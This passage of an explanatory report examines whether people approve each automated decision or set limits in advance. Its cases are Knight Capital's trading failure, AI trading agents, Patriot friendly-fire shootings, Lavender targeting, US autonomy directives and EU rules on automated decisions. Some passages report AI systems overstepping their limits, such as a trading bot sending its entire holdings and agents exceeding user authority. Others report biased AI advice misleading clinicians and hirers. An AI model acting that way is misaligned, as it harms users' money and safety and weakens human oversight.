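After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid sequence, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held, among other things, trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the system didn't block orders when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an automatic alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

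The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, which it would have to buy back.

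### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute.

| Time that passes | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 |
| 10 seconds, perhaps enough to read an alert | $1.7 million |
| 5 minutes, a quick diagnosis and decision | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

Knight took the loss later, when it disposed of the positions, so the table doesn't show how the loss actually grew. It still gives a sense of how little a person could have done. An engineer had to notice the problem, work out which system was responsible, and decide to disconnect a program that was also handling genuine orders. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

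An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. If further orders had been blocked then, a proportionate loss would have been about $140,000. A real limit would take a moment to register trades, and the account also held other positions, but even a hundred times that loss would have been only $14 million.

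Human approval of the 212 customer orders wouldn't have helped, because there was nothing wrong with them. Approval of each child order might have exposed the duplicates early, but it would be impractical in normal trading. Reviewing 4 million orders at thirty seconds each would take one person about 17 working years.

The SEC pointed to a missing control that a program could have applied: comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. In its simplest form, the test before each new child order would be:

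`shares already traded + shares in open child orders + new child order ≤ shares in the parent order`

Like binding in a payment, this ties what the software does to what the customer requested. Power Peg's counter enforced part of the same condition until Knight moved it.

People had time to prevent the failure before trading began. The first stage of the deployment took place five days before the opening on 1 August, and the first e-mail was sent nearly an hour and a half before it. The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the new code or monitoring the e-mails could have prevented the event.

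### Checks on every order, limits set by people

When Knight failed, it was already subject to the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in November 2010 to prevent such accidents. In explaining the rule, the SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC therefore considered controls inadequate unless they applied before the trade.

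The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject an order if:

- it would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size is outside set bounds, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
- it appears to be a duplicate
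- the customer may not trade that security, or the order breaks another rule that applies before a trade

Suppose a broker gives a hedge fund a limit of $50 million. The fund has $46 million in positions and $3 million in open orders. If its program sends an order for another $2 million, the total would reach $51 million, so the broker's system rejects the order without anyone reviewing it. The limit has to count open orders because otherwise a fast program could send hundreds of orders before the first one showed up as a position. Knight's limits for its trading groups didn't count open orders.

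The rule lets each broker set its own limits, so one that serves small investors can choose different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. In general, the broker must control the checks itself, a requirement that ended naked access. It must also review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must then certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

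Nothing in the rule requires a person to approve an individual order. Human decisions have moved to other points:

| Decision | Who or what decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether new trading code goes live | technicians, ideally with a second reviewer | before deployment |
| How much a customer or the firm may risk | people at the broker | in advance, with review at least yearly |
| Whether one order may proceed | a program | before it reaches the market |
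| Whether the controls comply | the chief executive | yearly |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own body for overseeing brokers, extended this approach to people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms by requiring them to register with it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* refers to a 2016 notice about this requirement.

A limit is a strict form of standing permission. It caps the total amount at risk, the software enforces it, and the chief executive must vouch for the arrangement.

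### How far the controls have worked

Knight's failure is weak evidence about how well automatic checks work, because Knight lacked the relevant ones. It is stronger evidence against relying on annual reviews and certification, which should have revealed that those checks were missing.

Knight's compliance staff had discussed the rule with the business and technology units and concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether the firm's written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only identify them.

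Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls complied. The chief executive didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. None of them had to decide in milliseconds, so speed can't explain the mistake. They were approving a summary of other people's work, and those people hadn't examined whether the controls complied.

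Knight had also received a smaller warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of the trading loss, so other firms probably had more to fear from a similar accident than from the penalty. But a firm's fear of loss doesn't protect everyone else. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones.

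One enforcement case isn't enough to estimate how often automatic checks catch faulty orders. When a limit blocks a faulty order, there is no loss to investigate, so successes are much harder to see than failures. The Knight case does show that a legal duty to have such checks doesn't guarantee that a firm will build them, even when its chief executive has to certify them.

### Stopping the whole market

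A broker's limits apply only to orders that pass through that broker. Many firms can each stay within their limits and still drive prices down together. On 6 May 2010, US stock prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered soon afterwards.

As a separate safeguard, exchanges stop trading in all shares for a time if a broad share index drops by a certain percentage in a day. People choose the percentage in advance, so nobody has to judge during the fall whether it is serious enough. The halt gives people time to cancel orders, look for a fault and decide what to do when trading resumes. The SEC includes trading halts among the exchange rules that a broker's system must check before it sends an order.

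A market-wide halt also stops investors whose orders have nothing to do with the problem. It would probably have done little about Knight, because the firm's unwanted purchases and short sales were nearly equal in value. They could distort the prices of dozens of companies without causing a large fall in the index.

### AI agents in ordinary investors' accounts

Most private investors aren't competing for a price that lasts a few milliseconds, so they usually have time to approve each order. Whether to do so became a practical choice in 2026, when several US brokers let customers connect AI agents to their accounts.

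Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, introduced agentic trading on 27 May. Customers could preview trades if they wanted, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Robinhood's announcement (2026) promised previews "when appropriate". The company warned in its customer instructions, *Trading with your agent*, that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it not to ask.

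By the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertised a review of each trade before the agent places it, with approvals "turned on by default". Per-order approval has returned in at least one part of the market. But the same page announces an upcoming feature for agents that research and trade continuously, and a customer who wants an agent to trade while she sleeps has a reason to switch approvals off. Many users of coding agents have already removed the cautious default those agents started with.

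Other companies let customers approve an agent or set its rules and limits instead of approving each order. Finder's *What happens to your money* compares their terms. At Public, the customer approves each agent before it starts. SoFi's Composer follows trading rules that the customer sets and can test on past prices. Coinbase lets customers limit the capital an agent may use and the size of each trade. These arrangements resemble those at professional firms, except that private customers have to choose suitable rules and limits themselves.

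Finder also describes a February 2026 accident involving an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which was operating outside any brokerage account. The bot tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip but sent its entire holdings, which it valued at about a quarter of a million dollars, even though its builder had instructed it to "make no mistakes". A cap on the size of each transfer could have prevented this without human supervision.

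Agents may soon place a substantial share of small investors' trades. The US chief executive of the broker Moomoo estimated that they could execute some 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, though this is a seller's forecast about its own product. A 19-year-old customer of another broker told the paper that his agent ran an options strategy that would be nearly impossible to execute otherwise. The agent searches large amounts of trading data for big purchases and then tries to profit from the momentum, so he could miss the price he wants if he had to approve each trade.

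### What regulators have asked of trading agents

US regulators have warned about trading agents, but their statements in 2025 and 2026 mostly apply existing duties to the new technology. In December 2025, FINRA's list of risks for brokers included agents that act without human validation and approval and agents that exceed their user's authority. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert's account of talks with member firms, includes "trade execution agents" among the types that firms were beginning to explore, but adds no new requirements.

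Atkins took a similar position in May 2026, arguing that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they use but that the SEC won't dictate which models they choose. In October, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He recommended keeping people involved "where appropriate" and making named employees accountable. That month, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance, which might come too late (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

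It is less clear how these duties divide between a broker and a customer's agent. Robinhood tells customers that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents they connect, and that they assume all risk for the agents' orders. The Market Access Rule still covers orders that customers send through a broker, and it makes no exception for orders written by an AI model. The checks it requires should therefore catch an agent that sends the same order a thousand times, but they won't catch one that misreads a request and buys a normal amount of the wrong company's shares. The customer's approval may be the only check for that mistake before the trade.

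In a letter of 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's obligations. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits and procedures for approving trades, and requested answers by 31 July.

The letter raises another risk that approval of individual orders can't address. If many agents learn from similar data, they may respond to the same news by selling the same shares at once. Each customer might find her agent's proposal reasonable and approve it, and every order might be well within the broker's limits. A market-wide halt could interrupt the selling, but only after prices had fallen far enough to trigger it.

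## Human judgment in weapon systems when time is short

Trading firms stopped approving individual orders because a few seconds' delay could lose the trade. Air-defence crews work under similar time pressure, but their mistakes can kill people. If a crew waits too long, an incoming missile may kill people at a base, but if the crew fires at the wrong object, it may kill those aboard a friendly aircraft.

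### Approval, veto or neither

Writers on military autonomy usually distinguish three arrangements:

- **In the loop:** the machine may find and track targets, but it doesn't fire until a person approves the engagement.
- **On the loop:** the machine selects targets and fires by itself, while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine selects targets and fires, and nobody supervises it.

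Only the first arrangement is a checkpoint. With a veto, the weapon fires if the person does nothing, whether she agrees, hesitates or hasn't noticed. Even in the third, somebody decided when and where to switch the weapon on, which amounts to a standing permission.

### What the American directive requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

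The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, and it sets conditions for building such weapons. For example, a ship's captain who switches on automatic missile defence for two hours while crossing a dangerous strait has exercised judgment over the use of force, though she approves none of the shots. The US government took this position in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

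Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, maps the usual terms onto the Pentagon's categories. They work roughly like this:

| Pentagon category | Who selects the target | Special review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (in the loop) | the operator | no |
| Operator-supervised autonomous (on the loop) | the weapon, while an operator can intervene | yes, except for certain defensive uses |
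| Other autonomous | the weapon | yes, except for certain non-lethal weapons |

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. The operator therefore has to choose targets that exist at the time, much as someone approving a payment has to name a payee.

In the senior review, three high officials must approve the weapon as a whole before formal development and again before the military puts it into use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The defensive exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for slower methods. It applies only to weapons that target objects such as missiles, and these weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

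The directive also requires an activated weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon has never defined an "appropriate" level of judgment or settled who decides what is appropriate. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 revision of the policy left the phrase unchanged and that the phrase was central to the American position at the United Nations.

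On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The directive had no fixed revision cycle before then, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due on 3 September, but no replacement seems to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

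### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies the object by features such as speed and flight path, and the crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen. The crew must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, published in 2004, gives roughly this sequence:

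1. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.
2. As the Tornado came down towards its base, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for this class covered many missiles from around the world and were very broad.
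3. Patriot sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself. No answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power.
4. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats more than the ones they would meet in Iraq, and it didn't focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

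The people at the human checkpoint approved the shot, but almost all their evidence came from the machine. A second confirmation step would have shown them the same symbol again, while a link to headquarters might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was in that place.

On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The radar turned out to belong to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot side had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

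Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of the directive, describes this last case in more detail in his book *Army of None* (2018). In his account, the system was in automatic mode but couldn't fire because its launchers were on standby. He writes that an officer saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to "ready", which was enough to make the system fire.

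In a 2005 summary, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it covered, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, along with better displays, software and training.

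### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Time can also run short because there are too many decisions. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

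A person still approved each target. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, often only to confirm that the marked person was a man, and described himself as a "stamp of approval". According to the investigation, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate before adopting it widely.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list would include about 3,700 people whom the military didn't mean to mark. Asking whether the person is a man catches only the mistakes that involve women. It misses any man who shares a militant's name or has inherited a militant's phone.

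The Israeli military denied to the *Guardian* that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the army could have required an independent examination and officers could have spent only 20 seconds on it. But outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second check was, how the army established the error rate, or how many of the 37,000 it attacked because of Lavender. Records of when each officer opened and approved each name could settle much of this, if they exist and the military releases them.

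A suspect asleep at home, unlike an incoming missile, leaves time for a longer check, and the army could have given its officers that time by approving fewer targets a day. Their situation was closer to that of an office official signing off a long list of computer recommendations than to that of the Patriot crew, which had a minute to decide.

Strikes of this kind might not count as autonomous under the American definitions, because a person formally selects each target. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the process from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The software that proposes targets would then face the same scrutiny as the weapon that hits them.

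### When silence means yes

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, criticises designs that give humans only a veto in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that if a system acts by default and finishes before anyone can step in, it has in practice acted without authority. The commander is responsible for the result but never made the decision. An enemy who knows this can plan around the supervision.

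A simple calculation shows how much the default matters. Let p be the chance that the person reaches an answer in time, and c the catch rate when she does. The share of mistaken engagements that each design prevents is:

`approve-first: 1 − p(1 − c)`

`veto-only: p × c`

Suppose she answers in time in 30% of cases. When she does, she recognises 80% of the mistaken targets and correctly lets the system fire at 90% of the real missiles. (These numbers are invented.)

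| | Mistaken engagements prevented | Real missiles engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Approve-first | 94% | 27% |
| Veto-only | 24% | 97% |

The person is equally careful in both rows. The rows differ by 70 percentage points in each column, which is the share of cases where she doesn't answer in time. If she never has time to answer, a veto stops no shots and required approval stops all of them, including those that would have saved her.

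The choice of default therefore depends on the alarms nobody answers. If q is the share of those alarms that are mistaken, F the harm of a mistaken shot and M the harm of a missed attack, approve-first is better when:

`q × F > (1 − q) × M`

Patriot's record in 2003 gives a very rough idea of q. The system engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of these engagements were mistaken. At that rate, holding fire is the better default only if a mistaken shot does at least four and a half times as much harm as letting a real missile through. Eleven cases are far too few for a firm estimate, and they mix two kinds of alarm. All nine real attacks were ballistic missiles, while the Tornado had appeared as an anti-radiation missile. Automatic fire may have made much more sense against apparent ballistic missiles than against apparent anti-radiation missiles.

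Oktenli proposes that a system should wait for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort if it hasn't received authorisation by the end. A separate mechanism outside the AI model would enforce this, so an enemy couldn't get around the rule by deceiving the model. Low-stakes actions, such as moving a sensor, could go ahead without approval. He also warns that checking each step separately would miss an attack made up of hundreds of small steps that each look harmless.

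### When waiting costs lives

Aborting is safe only when it is safe to do nothing. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office found the following year that a timing error in a Patriot battery's software had kept it from engaging the missile. The deaths show how much harm a missed engagement can do, although nobody there was waiting for human approval. If a crew facing twenty missiles at once had to read a prompt for each one, the delay could kill some of them.

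This argument is strong for missile defence because the possible targets are few and physically distinctive, the threat is immediate, and the crew can set the area and time in advance. The directive's exemption follows the same reasoning.

The argument for attacking at machine speed is broader and rests on less evidence. Its supporters expect a military that requires human approval before its weapons attack to lose to one that doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Oktenli accepts part of this reasoning. He opposes slowing every system to human speed because an adversary may not do the same.

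Whether this holds depends on the kind of attack. A few seconds may decide who survives a fight between drone swarms, but the planners of a strike on a building have usually had hours or days, and a final human check takes little of that time. Moving fast also gives adversaries a chance to interfere. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter about the coming update of the directive, warned that they could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating systems the US had fielded in haste. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including by systems that only recommend targets.

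### The American dispute of 2026

In April 2026, the US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future, which envisions a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be able to veto actions instead of approving them beforehand. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for the results.

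A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The official's reply and the chapter can both be true, since the reply is about current practice and the chapter is about what may come later.

Anthropic had meanwhile fallen out with the Pentagon over the same question. The Pentagon ran Anthropic's models on its classified networks and used them in operations against Iran. Early in 2026 it insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exclusions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic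 a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

This dispute was about who sets the limit on firing without human judgment, which hardly anyone involved openly proposed. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command set it. Anthropic's contract terms would have added another check, held by a private company that is not accountable to voters but knows its models' failures well.

The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

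With the suppliers' limits gone, more depends on the Pentagon's own checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results, which the GAO published in October. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the results show gaps in preparation more than failures in use.

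The Pentagon is also setting up an organisation for such weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered steps towards an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army's instructions the next day included faster fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems by fiscal year 2028.

### The United Nations talks

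Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has drafted possible elements of an agreement. In outline, the agreement would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Its requirements for human judgment and control would depend on the context.

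The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The group's mandate runs to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for further talks in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The United States voted against a similar resolution the following year. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants a ban and has called such weapons "morally repugnant".

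Much of the disagreement is over wording. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", which suggests that a person must be able to direct what the weapon does. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", can be satisfied earlier, when a commander decides to use the weapon. Allies use wording that falls in between. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum time or specifies what the person must be able to see, so the Patriot crew's minute might satisfy all of them.

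### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

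The three allies' promise covers both a leader's decision and the information on which it is based, but the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A president could therefore comply with the statement while relying entirely on a machine's warning that missiles were on their way.

In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a false warning of this kind. A satellite system reported five American missiles, and he had minutes to tell his superiors whether he believed it. He reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had an independent reason to doubt the system. Also, nothing would launch automatically if he hesitated.

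### Whom the texts bind

These texts differ in their legal force:

| Text | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | the Department of Defense | internal policy, which the department can rewrite |
| NSPM-11 | federal national-security agencies | presidential order; gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court |
| Pentagon principles for responsible AI | its project teams | guidance set out in a memo |
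| Geneva draft | nobody yet | would need consensus, then each state's consent |
| Nuclear statements of 2022 and 2024 | the governments that made them | political promises |

The directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out. It also excludes cyber operations, where AI agents can already act without a person at the keyboard.

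Congress could turn part of this policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also bar AI from deciding on the use of nuclear weapons, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. If it passes, a defence secretary could no longer drop the human judgment requirement by rewriting a directive. The Pentagon could still argue that a human veto, or a decision made hours before the shot, is an appropriate level of judgment.

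## Laws that require a person to sign off decisions about people

Military policy leaves open whether "human judgment" means approving a shot or only deciding, hours earlier, to switch the weapon on. Laws on civilian decisions have a similar problem. If a computer gives a loan applicant a low score and a bank clerk then refuses the loan, it isn't obvious whether the computer or the clerk made the decision.

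### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22 has three exceptions: a company may decide automatically if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law allows it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The human may get involved only after the decision, and only if the person asks, so Article 22 doesn't always guarantee human approval beforehand.

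The word "solely" also seems to let companies avoid the law easily by putting a clerk at the end of the process and saying that a person decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on a similar division of labour. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

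The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.
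4. If only the bank's refusal counted, applicants would fall into a gap. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Producing a score can therefore itself be an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

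The court gave no number for how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the result depends on a finding of fact about what banks did with the scores. A bank whose clerks refused 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score would look like the one in the judgment, but the judgment does not settle the case of a bank whose clerks refused 60. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) took the broad view that automated decisions, including those made with AI, must not play a decisive role.

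Like a developer who approves nearly every request, a clerk who nearly always follows the score isn't necessarily careless, since most low scores may be accurate. The court didn't have to decide whether the clerk was careless, because it looked at the score's influence and not at the clerk's attention. But under a test based only on influence, a bank would, oddly, do better if its clerks overruled the score at random.

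### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act covers the overseer more directly. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including certain uses in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under the current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

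- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Most of Article 14 lets the overseer intervene but doesn't require her to approve each decision. It requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats double confirmation as disproportionate, though these are among the uses where a false match could do most harm.

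Nobody knows how well Article 14 works, because it doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for uses such as hiring and credit scoring in August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

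In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough. The Act makes the provider, which builds the system, responsible for this awareness, but the bias also depends on where and how people use the system. For example, a provider may warn about the bias clearly in the manual, but an employer may still give each clerk 300 files a day, too many to check carefully.

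### Whether overseers correct bad advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Each read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

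Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also showed them deliberately biased predictions, such as ones that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The clinicians had the training and full authority to reject these predictions, but their accuracy still fell 11.3 points below their baseline.

About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly led to the prediction. For the biased predictions, the highlights fell on irrelevant parts of the image, which could have warned an attentive clinician. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over biased advice without an explanation could easily have been due to chance. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies on interpretation tools to help overseers. However, the study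 tested only one simple kind of explanation, and the clinicians were answering an online survey with no patient in front of them.

In a second experiment, on hiring, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*) asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with an AI system's recommendations beside the CVs. The candidates had comparable qualifications but differed in apparent race. People who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, people also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

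The 90% is the highest figure, not the average, and the participants weren't making real hiring decisions. The comparison with the neutral AI still matters, because similar participants chose evenly when the advice was unbiased. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be influenced by them. Taking a test of their own unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype.

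### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the insurer Cigna had handled this duty for more than a decade. Its system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), was much simpler than modern AI:

1. Cigna drew up a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis.
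2. A computer compared incoming claims with the list and flagged those that didn't match.
3. One of the company's doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to former employees, the doctors didn't open the patients' files.
4. The patient received a letter, signed by the doctor, which could say that the test was not "medically necessary".

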